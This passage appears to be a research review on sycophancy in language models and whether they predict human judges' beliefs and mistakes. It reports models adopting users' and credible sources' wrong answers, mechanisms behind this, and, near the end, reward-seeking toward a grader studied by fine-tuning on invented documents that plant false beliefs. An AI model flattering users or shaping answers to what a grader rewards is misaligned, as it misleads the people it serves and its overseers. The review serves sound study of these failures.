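A shift toward the user's view can also improve an estimate by accident. Atwell and colleagues asked models for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, and compared each model's final estimate with the formula's result. The user's opinion usually moved the estimate further from that result when the model had reacted too strongly to the evidence, and closer to it when the model had reacted too weakly.

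Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found much larger effects in seven models with around 7 billion parameters. Before each multiple-choice question, the user named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). This figure includes cases in which the model would have made the same mistake anyway. A model that is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options would pick the user's option 20% of the time even if the user gave no opinion. Some of the seven, such as Pythia and OPT, are weak enough for this to matter. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this problem by analyzing only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion.

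Wang and colleagues also found that agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe"). This fits the extra effect of the user in the other experiment.

Stronger models can be harder to sway on everyday questions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese searches. When the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. Yet DeepSeek's model, when answering without written reasoning, changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "uncertain". Since its accuracy fell so little, many of its other answers must have become correct even though the user was wrong. Some of the changes were therefore probably due to instability,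 which any added sentence might cause.

### Claims from other sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of *in-context updating*, which means revising an answer based on information in the prompt. A useful model has to do this, for example to accept a correction. It becomes sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported opinion more weight than it deserves. The paper argues that the usual explanation, that models agree with users because people reward agreement when they rate answers, overstates the user's role.

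Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option plausible, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most likely. They varied the source of the claim, which could be the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool that the model had called.

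The models adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a third party without credentials, but far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible. They followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. The lookup tool was especially persuasive, and most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer.

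The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and another source disagree. In one, a university professor endorses one wrong answer and the user believes another. The researchers repeated each prompt with the answers swapped, to control for one answer being more attractive than the other. When the models changed their answer, they switched to the more credible source's answer more often than to the user's, in many cases by a large margin. This is poor evidence for a human simulator aimed at the user, which would give the user's answer whatever the professor said.

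### When the user will not see the answer

A model might still agree with users because they will read its reply. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount either way.

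The models could have produced this result by ignoring the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also added a second decision to some prompts. In one version, choosing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" always earned 0.4, so RELAY was best when the user could see the response and SAFE was best when only the grader could. In other versions, SAFE was always better, so a model couldn't succeed by choosing RELAY whenever the user was present. These checks indicated that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information.

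The result makes it unlikely that these models agree with users only to please whoever is reading. But human approval during training could still be a cause. If people rewarded a model for agreeing, it might have learned to give opinions too much weight in general, and it would then do so in private too. The private grader also had the correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether a model would adapt to a labeler's false beliefs. Testing that would require a grader who makes mistakes.

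### The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5

Following a claim is sometimes the right thing to do. Shapira and colleagues therefore ran a comparison in which half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and the added claim gave the correct answer. The two Claude models differed enormously:

| Who endorses the answer | Opus 5 adopts it | Sonnet 5 adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
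| A credible source | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better on a test that measured only agreement with the user, but it was also far less willing to accept an answer from a credible source, including when its own answer was wrong. This might be because it was more confident in its first answers, so the researchers also compared each model with itself under different instructions. System prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user also made models less responsive to credible sources. Across the four commercial models, the reductions in agreement with the user and in responsiveness to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

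The gap also shows why a sycophancy rate is a poor measure of the ability to predict beliefs. Sonnet 5's rate is nearly four times Opus 5's, but the user's belief is written in the prompt, and Opus 5 can presumably interpret "I believe the answer is C" as well as Sonnet 5 can. The models differ in how they respond to that statement.

### Expertise and reliability

The strong effect of credible sources seems to conflict with another result from Wang and colleagues. When users introduced themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, the stated level changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the three levels of expertise largely overlapped. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models ignored expertise because they did not represent it.

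One likely reason for the difference is that these users were describing themselves, whereas the credible sources in the newer experiment were other people or publications. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested both kinds of claim on 14 open-weight models with about 42,000 factual questions. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points when users called themselves experts. But accuracy fell by 16 points when the user reported that an expert in the field had given a wrong answer.

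This difference is hard to justify as a rational response to evidence, because a user can invent an expert as easily as a credential. The wording itself evidently matters. In the most damaging version, the user said that "we" thought a wrong answer was correct, then asked "What do we think the answer is?" Accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. Accuracy hardly changed when users said that they would be evaluating the response or that they always trusted AI.

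Other experiments suggest that the null result on expertise depends on the set-up. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a hint to medical questions saying that someone believed a wrong answer was right. The hint had almost no effect when that person was a first-year medical student, but it reduced accuracy more with each step up in rank. When the person was a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 15% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B.

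Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the model's size and age can't explain the disagreement. They put the user's opinion before the question, whereas the medical hints came after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving a claim from the beginning of the prompt to the end increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. But Seo and colleagues also put opinions after the question, and users' claims about their own expertise still made little difference.

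In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), when users challenged an answer a model had already given, the model was generally more likely to give way the more expertise they claimed. In GPT-5.4, however, claimed expertise changed only how the likelihood of giving way increased with the model's own uncertainty. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that who holds a belief, such as a human expert, a friend or another language model, can matter more than the information in it.

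These results bear on whether a model treats an opinion as evidence or as the answer to give. A truthful reporter should give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's. A human simulator aimed at the user should give the user's answer in both cases, because it reports what the user believes regardless of expertise. The null result on users' expertise therefore fits either a human simulator or a model that copies opinions. The response to source reliability, including in the four commercial models, fits a model that treats claims as evidence but often gives them too much weight.

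### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

If sycophancy is a form of in-context updating, the two should depend on some of the same parts of a network. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by *pruning* a small number of *weights*, the connection strengths that training adjusts. Pruning a weight means setting it to zero.

For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely a set of 512 sycophantic answers would become without it. The estimate is the average of

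−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*,

where ℓ is the loss on an answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely, and ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. From the rest, they pruned the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same wording, targeted pruning reduced the share of answers that Llama changed under the user's influence from 57.4% to 37.5%. In Qwen, the share fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Pruning 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The targeted pruning also reduced sycophancy when users gave arguments or challenged an earlier answer, and it barely changed performance on most unrelated tests.

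But it also weakened useful updating. Llama became less responsive to sources that the prompt described as reliable, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved a source other than the user. The table shows how far, in log odds, a claim moved Llama toward the asserted answer.

| Claim | From the user, before pruning | From the user, after | From a reliable source, before | From a reliable source, after |
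|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when Llama was wrong | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Wrong, when Llama was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |

Pruning reduced sycophancy in both models partly by making them less responsive to users' claims in general, including correct ones. Llama's response to correct claims fell by about half, and its response to wrong claims fell by somewhat less. Qwen's response to wrong claims fell more than its response to correct ones.

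Shapira and colleagues then selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. The sycophancy set contained 39% of these weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples reproduced about 85% of the set in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while selecting weights for recalling facts reproduced about 1%. The overlap is therefore substantial, but less than half of what one would expect if the two behaviors used the same weights. Some of the remaining weights may respond specifically to the user.

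The pruning did not consistently reduce flattery in feedback or excessive agreement with users' moral and personal judgments. The evidence for in-context updating is therefore limited to factual sycophancy, and other kinds may work differently.

### How an opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how users' stated opinions affect processing inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the model correctly answers (D), helium, on its own but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user says "I believe the answer is (B)".

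To find where the opinion takes effect, the researchers took activations from the end of the prompt without the opinion and patched them into the prompt with it, one layer at a time. After each patch, they checked whether the model answered "D" again.

They also had to find out at which layer the model settles on any answer. They used a prompt that stated no opinion, with the answer letters for helium and hydrogen swapped, and the model now correctly answered "B". Patching in activations from the original prompt could change this answer only at layers where the model had already retrieved its answer.

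In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, patching began to reverse the opinion's effect around layer 12. In the prompt with swapped letters, patching had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion thus reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases which answer the model retrieves. The order was the same in the other two models.

A small group of early attention heads carries much of the opinion's effect. The researchers kept only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, so the sycophancy rate started at 100%. Replacing the outputs of four heads in Llama with their outputs from the prompt without an opinion reduced the rate to 13.5%.

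These heads do more than copy a letter or word. When the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. Moving an early head's output into an unrelated question did little to make the original wrong answer more likely. The effect was about a fifth as large as for the later heads that retrieve answers. The early heads therefore seem mainly to point to an answer in the current prompt, much like the position tags that models use in false-belief stories.

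However, the mechanism does not seem to depend on anyone being said to hold the belief. Chen and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Llama with the version that had only been pretrained. Because the pretrained version has no established roles for a user and an assistant, they replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in the two versions. The ten strongest heads in the fine-tuned model had more than twice the effect they had before fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a mechanism for adopting asserted answers, which later training strengthens.

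When the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four of the ten most important attention heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the others carried the model's original correct answer and apparently served to suppress it.

This account describes how small models choose a single answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) found that four small reasoning models came to agree with the user gradually as they wrote. In one example, a user says a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests a wrong answer to a question about tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favors the correct answer, then mentions the tsunami and switches to the user's suggestion. Removing a single sentence like the one about the tsunami often made the model much more likely to reach the right answer. The effect of a user's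 opinion can therefore depend on what the model writes later, as well as on the first few layers that process the opinion.

### Copying a view and predicting one

In all these experiments on stated opinions, the prompt includes the answer the user favors or describes it closely enough to identify it. A model can follow that opinion by giving more probability to the answer indicated in the prompt. This doesn't require information about what the user has seen, how they reason or which mistakes they tend to make. When an engineer overlooks a bug and approves the code, the model has no stated wrong opinion to copy before it receives the label. So even Sonnet 5's 78% isn't evidence that it could predict a view the user had not stated.

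One could reply that a model already tracks beliefs if it registers *whose* view it is given. Models respond more strongly to a user than to a third party without credentials, which they wouldn't do if they ignored whose view it was. Duszenko found another sign of this in written reasoning, where the word "user" appeared ten times as often in sentences that committed a model to the user's wrong answer as in sentences that committed it to the right one. Attributing a view to the correct person is a real ability, and *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests it separately by telling models what two people, James and Mary, believe.

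The reply is correct but covers only part of what predicting a labeler requires. Sycophancy shows that a person's view can reach the part of the model that produces the answer. If labelers put their opinions in the prompt and then reward agreement, this could even let a model partly predict the labelers. But sycophancy doesn't show that the model can infer an unstated belief from someone's evidence and habits. The extra effect of "I believe" could also be a learned response to those words, without any lasting record of what the user thinks.

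An experiment could separate these abilities by using a mistake whose result does not appear in the prompt. Suppose the user asks for the average speed of a trip made at 30 km/h one way and 60 km/h back. The correct answer is again 40, and the mistake of averaging the two speeds gives 45. Researchers could compare the probability of "45" in four versions of the prompt:

1. The user asks the question and adds nothing.
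2. The user mentions that their brother worked out two earlier round trips, getting 30 for speeds of 20 and 40, and 60 for speeds of 50 and 70.
3. The user mentions having worked out those two trips themselves, with the same results.
4. The user says that they think the answer is 45.

The method can be inferred from the errors in the earlier results, but the prompt doesn't state it or the number 45. The brother is a control, because a model might imitate the wrong examples no matter whose they were. If "45" became more likely only in the fourth version, copying would be enough to explain the model's sycophancy. If it became more likely in the third version than in the second, that would be evidence the model had inferred the user's unstated belief and moved toward it.

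In a separate run of the third version, the researchers could ask the model what the user would answer. A model that predicted 45 for the user but gave 40 as its own answer could anticipate the mistake without tending to repeat it. The researchers would need to test many such mistakes, including unusual ones, since models have probably read about the average-speed error many times.

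## Predicting how particular people answer, including their mistakes

A user who writes "I think the answer is 45" has already told the model what to predict. In a harder test, researchers hide people's answers, ask a model to predict them, and compare the predictions with the real answers. They have done this with survey groups, individuals, people who label training data, and students. The student results matter most for honesty training because students' answers include many mistakes, and a human simulator has to predict its labelers' mistakes.

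### Groups of people

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had a language model answer questions as a series of personas, each described by a demographic profile. Researchers now often call these sets of answers "silicon samples". Early results were encouraging, but most studies tested only one or two models on a narrow task.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and factual quizzes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The prompt describes a group of people and gives a multiple-choice question. The model then estimates what percentage of the group chose each option. Its score is

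100 × (1 − *D*(people, model) / *D*(people, equal shares)),

where *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores 0. (To avoid dividing by zero on evenly split questions, the benchmark averages the denominator over each dataset.)

Suppose 70% of a group answers "yes" and 30% "no". Predicting an even split would be off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 90% "yes" is off by the same amount, so it scores 0 even though it identified the majority view. A prediction of 82% would be off by 12 points and score 40.

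The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, so today's best models may well score higher. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

The five best models did slightly worse at predicting a specific group's answers than the general population's. The drop was about 1 point for groups defined by gender and 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so these drops are probably larger than usual.

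Even the best models did very badly on questions about belief in conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had predicted an equal share for every answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may stop them from simulating views that this training discourages. In that case, the models might have information about who holds these false beliefs but fail to use it when they answer.

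Fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised their scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them where people were closely divided. On questions with two options, it lowered scores when the split was closer than roughly 76–24. The lower scores might not matter much for a reporter that only has to match the most common label, since labelers who share a mistake give the same answer.

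### One person at a time

A *digital twin* is a model that answers as one particular person, using information that person has provided. People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a score of 1 means the twin predicts a person's answers as well as that person repeats them two weeks later.

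In 2024, Park and colleagues used interviews with 1,052 people to build digital twins, language models set up to answer as each person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that twins given both interviews and survey answers were 86% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. Twins given only demographic information reached 74%, so much of the accuracy did not depend on knowing the person in detail.

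A larger dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. When participants answered some of the questions again, their agreement with their earlier answers averaged 81.7%. Simulations of the participants ("twins") based on GPT-4.1-mini reached 71.7% agreement, or 88% of the participants' own figure.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a numerical answer earns partial credit for being close. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5. A twin that always answers 3, using no information about the person, will be off by 1.2 points on average. That is 30% of the scale's range, so the twin will be scored as 70% accurate.

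A twin can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who answers "yes" 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues therefore tested whether the twins could predict how individuals differ from the average. They used 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, mostly on well-known errors and biases in judgment. Each experiment compares two groups of people who saw different versions of a question. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each version from the individual answers, then correlated people's differences from the average with those of their twins. The table gives four of the results, with effects measured in standard deviations of the answers within each version.

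| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation between people and their twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: describing the same outcomes as gains or losses | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring: mentioning an arbitrary number before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Outcome bias: judging a decision by how it turned out | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Proportion dominance: valuing the share of lives saved over the number | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

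The twins reproduced the framing effect but barely predicted who was more susceptible to it. Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. People's answers to a single question are noisy, so even an excellent model of a person would have a correlation well below 1. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small, fairly old model. But the correlation of 0.26 for proportion dominance suggests that noise alone doesn't explain the near-zero correlations.

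Twins also tend to be too similar to one another. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people and their twins had almost the same average score on a scale of personal skill with numbers (3.579 and 3.573), but the twins' answers varied less.

Newer models did somewhat better in a test of people's mistaken beliefs. In a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and estimated the other side's ratings. Each side thought the other was about twice as negative as it was. The overestimates averaged 30 points across four measures.

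Wang, Hunt and colleagues had six models predict these answers, then compared the overestimates implied by the predictions with the real ones. Predicting that each side judged the other correctly would give an average error of 30 points. GPT-5.4 was off by 23.3 and Qwen3.8-27B by 15.8, so both captured some of the misperception. Llama 4 Scout was off by 69.4, far worse than predicting no misperception. The models' training data may have included descriptions of the 2020 study.

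The models still had difficulty predicting which individuals gave unusually high or low answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six, at 0.22. If the labelers are partisans, the general tendency of partisans to exaggerate the other side's hostility could be enough to predict some of their mistakes. Predicting their mistakes in general would also require information about which labelers exaggerate, and by how much.

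### Labelers who disagree

People who label training data often disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict these disagreements. The labelers had judged whether online posts contained hate speech or expressed certain emotions, and which chatbot responses were more helpful. The models received the labelers' guidelines and estimated what share of labelers would give a particular label.

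If a share *p* of labelers give the label, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0 when they all agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. The researchers checked whether the models predicted high variance where the actual variance was high, and how far the predicted shares were from the actual ones.

Researchers compared DeepSeek's reasoning models, which learned from problems with checkable answers, with models that had the same starting point but learned from human feedback. On items where at least a third of the labelers disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models' estimates of how people would answer were more accurate in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items they were more accurate in 62%, so they did worse mainly where labelers disagreed most. The models trained on human feedback usually did better when told to think step by step, so reasoning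 was not harmful in itself. Training a model to find one correct answer may make it worse at estimating how many people would give a different answer.

Giving models five examples of how people had labeled other items usually improved their predictions about hate speech labels. When models predicted how people rated the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the examples never brought the predicted shares closer to the real ones. These comparisons show only which method was better, so even the better method could have been inaccurate. The labels are also mostly matters of judgment, so labelers in the minority aren't necessarily mistaken.

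### Models trained to predict preferences

Training on human feedback often includes a model whose whole purpose is to predict labelers' judgments. This *reward model* reads a question and an answer and produces a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually by assuming that the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

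where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. They adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices, then train another model to write answers that score highly. The SmartVault has a reward model of this kind, which learns to predict whether people will think the footage looks good.

Disagreement among labelers limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 70% of them prefer answer A, a reward model that doesn't know who is judging can match at most 70% of their choices on that pair. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether it has learned to detect what is true or what people find convincing. To tell these apart, researchers would need pairs in which people consistently prefer the false answer.

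Learning from ratings can help with this kind of prediction. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers wrote dialogues and several models suggested the next turn at each point. Five people rated each suggestion on whether it was reasonable and how closely it matched the human-written turn in content and style. Language models that judged the suggestions without special training did not reliably match these ratings. A combination of judges trained on the ratings correlated with them about 30% more strongly than single judges did, though some of that improvement may come from combining judges rather than from the training. The ratings also concern the quality of a conversation, so the judges could often predict them without anticipating anyone's mistakes.

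### Why average agreement can hide mistakes

If people answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, a model that always gives the right answer matches 90 of their answers. A model that predicts 5 of their 10 mistakes exactly, but also predicts 5 mistakes they don't make, matches 85 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, also 90 in total. So the overall score doesn't show whether a model predicts none of people's mistakes or half of them.

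*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) allows a direct test, with 1.7 million answers that 5,000 American schoolchildren gave to math problems on a learning website. In one problem, a batch of spice mix takes ¾ cup of chili powder, and the student must work out how many batches 9 cups will make. The answer is 12, but a student who multiplies 9 by 3 and ignores the denominator will write 27.

Four open-weight models received at least 50 of a student's earlier problems and answers, followed by a new problem and its correct answer. They had to predict the student's exact answer to the new problem. Each model made about 27,000 predictions for 500 students.

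| Model | All answers | When the student succeeded | When the student's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.3% | 72.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.2% | 62.9% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 38.5% | 57.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 35.5% | 50.3% | 13.5% |

The models' ranking by overall accuracy is the reverse of their ranking on wrong answers. Llama came first overall mainly because it usually predicted that the student would be right. Predicting even 10% of wrong answers is hard when students can type any number. Qwen did better on wrong answers, but without reasoning it predicted only half of the correct ones.

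The models also predicted whether the student would succeed. The researchers chose a roughly balanced sample, so always predicting success would have been right 51.3% of the time. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56.2% of the time. It predicted failure on 43% of the problems that students failed and on 32% of those they solved. If labelers were wrong on only 10% of questions and the same rates held, they would actually be wrong on about 13% of the questions where the model predicted a mistake. A reporter that gave a wrong answer whenever it expected a mistake would therefore match far fewer labels than a truthful one. It could still benefit a little by lowering its confidence on those questions.

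The website also counts an attempt as a failure if the student asked for a hint, even if the final answer was correct, so predicting failure partly means predicting who will ask for help. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it includes only wrong answers.

Seeing up to 400 of a student's earlier problems instead of 50 did not help the models predict the student's success. They apparently made little use of what the past answers showed about the student. Stronger models, or models trained on similar data, might do better.

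### Which questions people get wrong

A model could predict which questions people find hard without being able to predict who will get them wrong. In *FoundationalASSIST*, the models identified the harder of two problems 64–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-OSS-120B reached 80% when the difference in difficulty was large.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from medical licensing exams, the SAT and English reading tests. They compared the ratings with results from real test-takers, using a correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average across models was 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The models' ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the human results.

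Advanced models generally underestimated how much people would struggle. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a 1,031-question Brazilian national test.

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer the questions as a weak student, but this typically changed the models' accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT math questions right without a role and 91.4% as a weak student. The prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, so a model given examples of such students' work might have played the role better.

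In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models more detailed descriptions. They had ten open-weight models play classes of up to 300 students at four levels of ability, answering 631 multiple-choice math questions from a national American assessment. For each question, they compared the share of simulated students who got it right with the share of real students who did.

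Asking the models directly what percentage of students would succeed was almost useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14. The simulated classes did much better, with correlations of 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth grade and 0.82 for twelfth grade when the researchers combined three of the best models.

But models that were better at math generally simulated students less accurately. Gemma-2-9B, which answered 72% of the questions correctly on its own, simulated classes with correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 92% correctly, did relatively poorly. The weaker models may therefore have succeeded partly because they found the same questions hard as the students did, which doesn't require representing what someone else fails to understand. That similarity would be of little use to a human simulator that knows more than its labelers, because it would have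 to predict mistakes it wouldn't make itself.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests that a simulated examinee still needs enough knowledge and enough variation in its answers. A poor model may make mistakes unrelated to those of real examinees, and one that gets nearly everything right provides almost no information about which questions are harder. The correlations with real medical exam results were too weak to justify using models instead of testing the questions on people.

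### Which wrong answer people choose

To match a mistaken label exactly, a reporter has to predict the labeler's specific wrong answer. A student who adds ½ and ⅓ by adding the numerators and denominators separately will get ⅖. That mistake is common enough that a model could predict it for students in general, even if it couldn't identify which student would make it.

*FoundationalASSIST* tests whether models can predict students' most common mistakes on 236 multiple-choice problems. The models had the correct answer and had to choose the wrong one that students picked most often. Guessing would succeed 35.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B did no better than guessing, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 43.6%. Qwen3-80B reached 47.9% without reasoning and 40.2% with it. Some problems had only a few student answers, so the most common mistake in the data may not be the one students make most often.

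Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong answer in their simulated classes matched that of real classes on 31–47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking a wrong option at random would match 33% of the time on questions with four options and 25% on those with five. The simulated classes were therefore much better at predicting how many students would answer incorrectly than which wrong answer they would choose.

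Models also have trouble sticking to an assigned mistake when they simulate a student. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. All of them gave up the wrong answer at nearly the same high rate whether or not the feedback addressed their misconception. Encouraging them to consider whether the feedback was relevant did not solve the problem. A real student who had misunderstood fractions would presumably respond more to an explanation of fractions than to advice about something else.

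### Expecting people to be rational

Models may also predict people's mistakes poorly because they overestimate how well people reason. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with thousands of choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble has a higher *expected value*, the average payoff over many repetitions (0.5 × $10 = $5), but many people might prefer the certain $4.

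When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option that had the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices, so they were more accurate than always predicting the option with the higher expected value. Its predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose.

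These models are from 2024, and there is little evidence on whether newer ones make the same assumption about people. Newer models often reason rationally themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models maximized expected gains unless told otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models often gave rational answers to questions designed to reveal people's mistaken beliefs. But a model that avoids a mistake might still be able to predict that people will make it.

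The digital twins showed a slightly larger framing effect than people did, although this may be partly because the twins' answers varied less, which makes an effect look larger when measured in standard deviations. The lower variation can't explain why their anchoring effect was so small. These models seem to reproduce some human biases and miss others, so a general assumption that people are rational would not fully describe the models' mistakes.

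### What training on labels could add

Most of these tests asked models to predict people's answers without training them to do so. Honesty training would give a model many examples of its labelers' judgments, including their mistakes, so poor results from prompting alone don't show that a model couldn't learn those mistakes during training.

Researchers have already trained models to make human-like errors. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated wrong answers together with the misconceptions that could explain them, and selected examples by how consistent the two were. Training on these examples made models better at giving the wrong answer a particular misconception would produce, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a large body of similar work, much of it on fine-tuning models to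 predict students' mathematical errors.

This makes partial prediction more plausible than the low scores on individual mistakes suggest. A reporter only has to learn the misconceptions that many labelers share, and some models already have a modest ability to predict popular wrong answers. If each labeler makes different mistakes, the reporter has to learn much more about each of them, and the results for individual students and digital twins give little reason to think that current models do this well.

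Even if models predicted students' mistakes accurately, that would be limited evidence that they can predict people's beliefs in general, because the students could see the whole problem and the researchers tested the models on ordinary schoolwork. A model could learn every common mistake with fractions and still be unable to predict how the SmartVault's owner would interpret a new kind of tampering.

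## Whether training makes models answer from their picture of the judge

A model that can predict someone's mistake doesn't have to repeat it. It becomes a human simulator only if training makes it base its answers on its picture of the judge. Some researchers look for this by reading or changing how a model represents the judge. Others train models on labels with known mistakes and count how many the models copy.

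### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a *grader* scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often a program, such as a set of software tests, or another language model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same way as one that does whatever the grader rewards. This makes the two hard to tell apart, much like a direct translator and a human simulator on the SmartVault's easy cases.

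*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, the researchers change that belief by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that treat a false claim as an established fact. One claim is that the grader gives higher scores to Python programs that build lists with *comprehensions*, a compact one-line form, than to those that use longer loops. The choice between the two is purely a matter of style.

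Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier, but the model might not believe it or might take it for a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The documents also never show AI models following the grader's preferences, because a model could then simply imitate that behavior.

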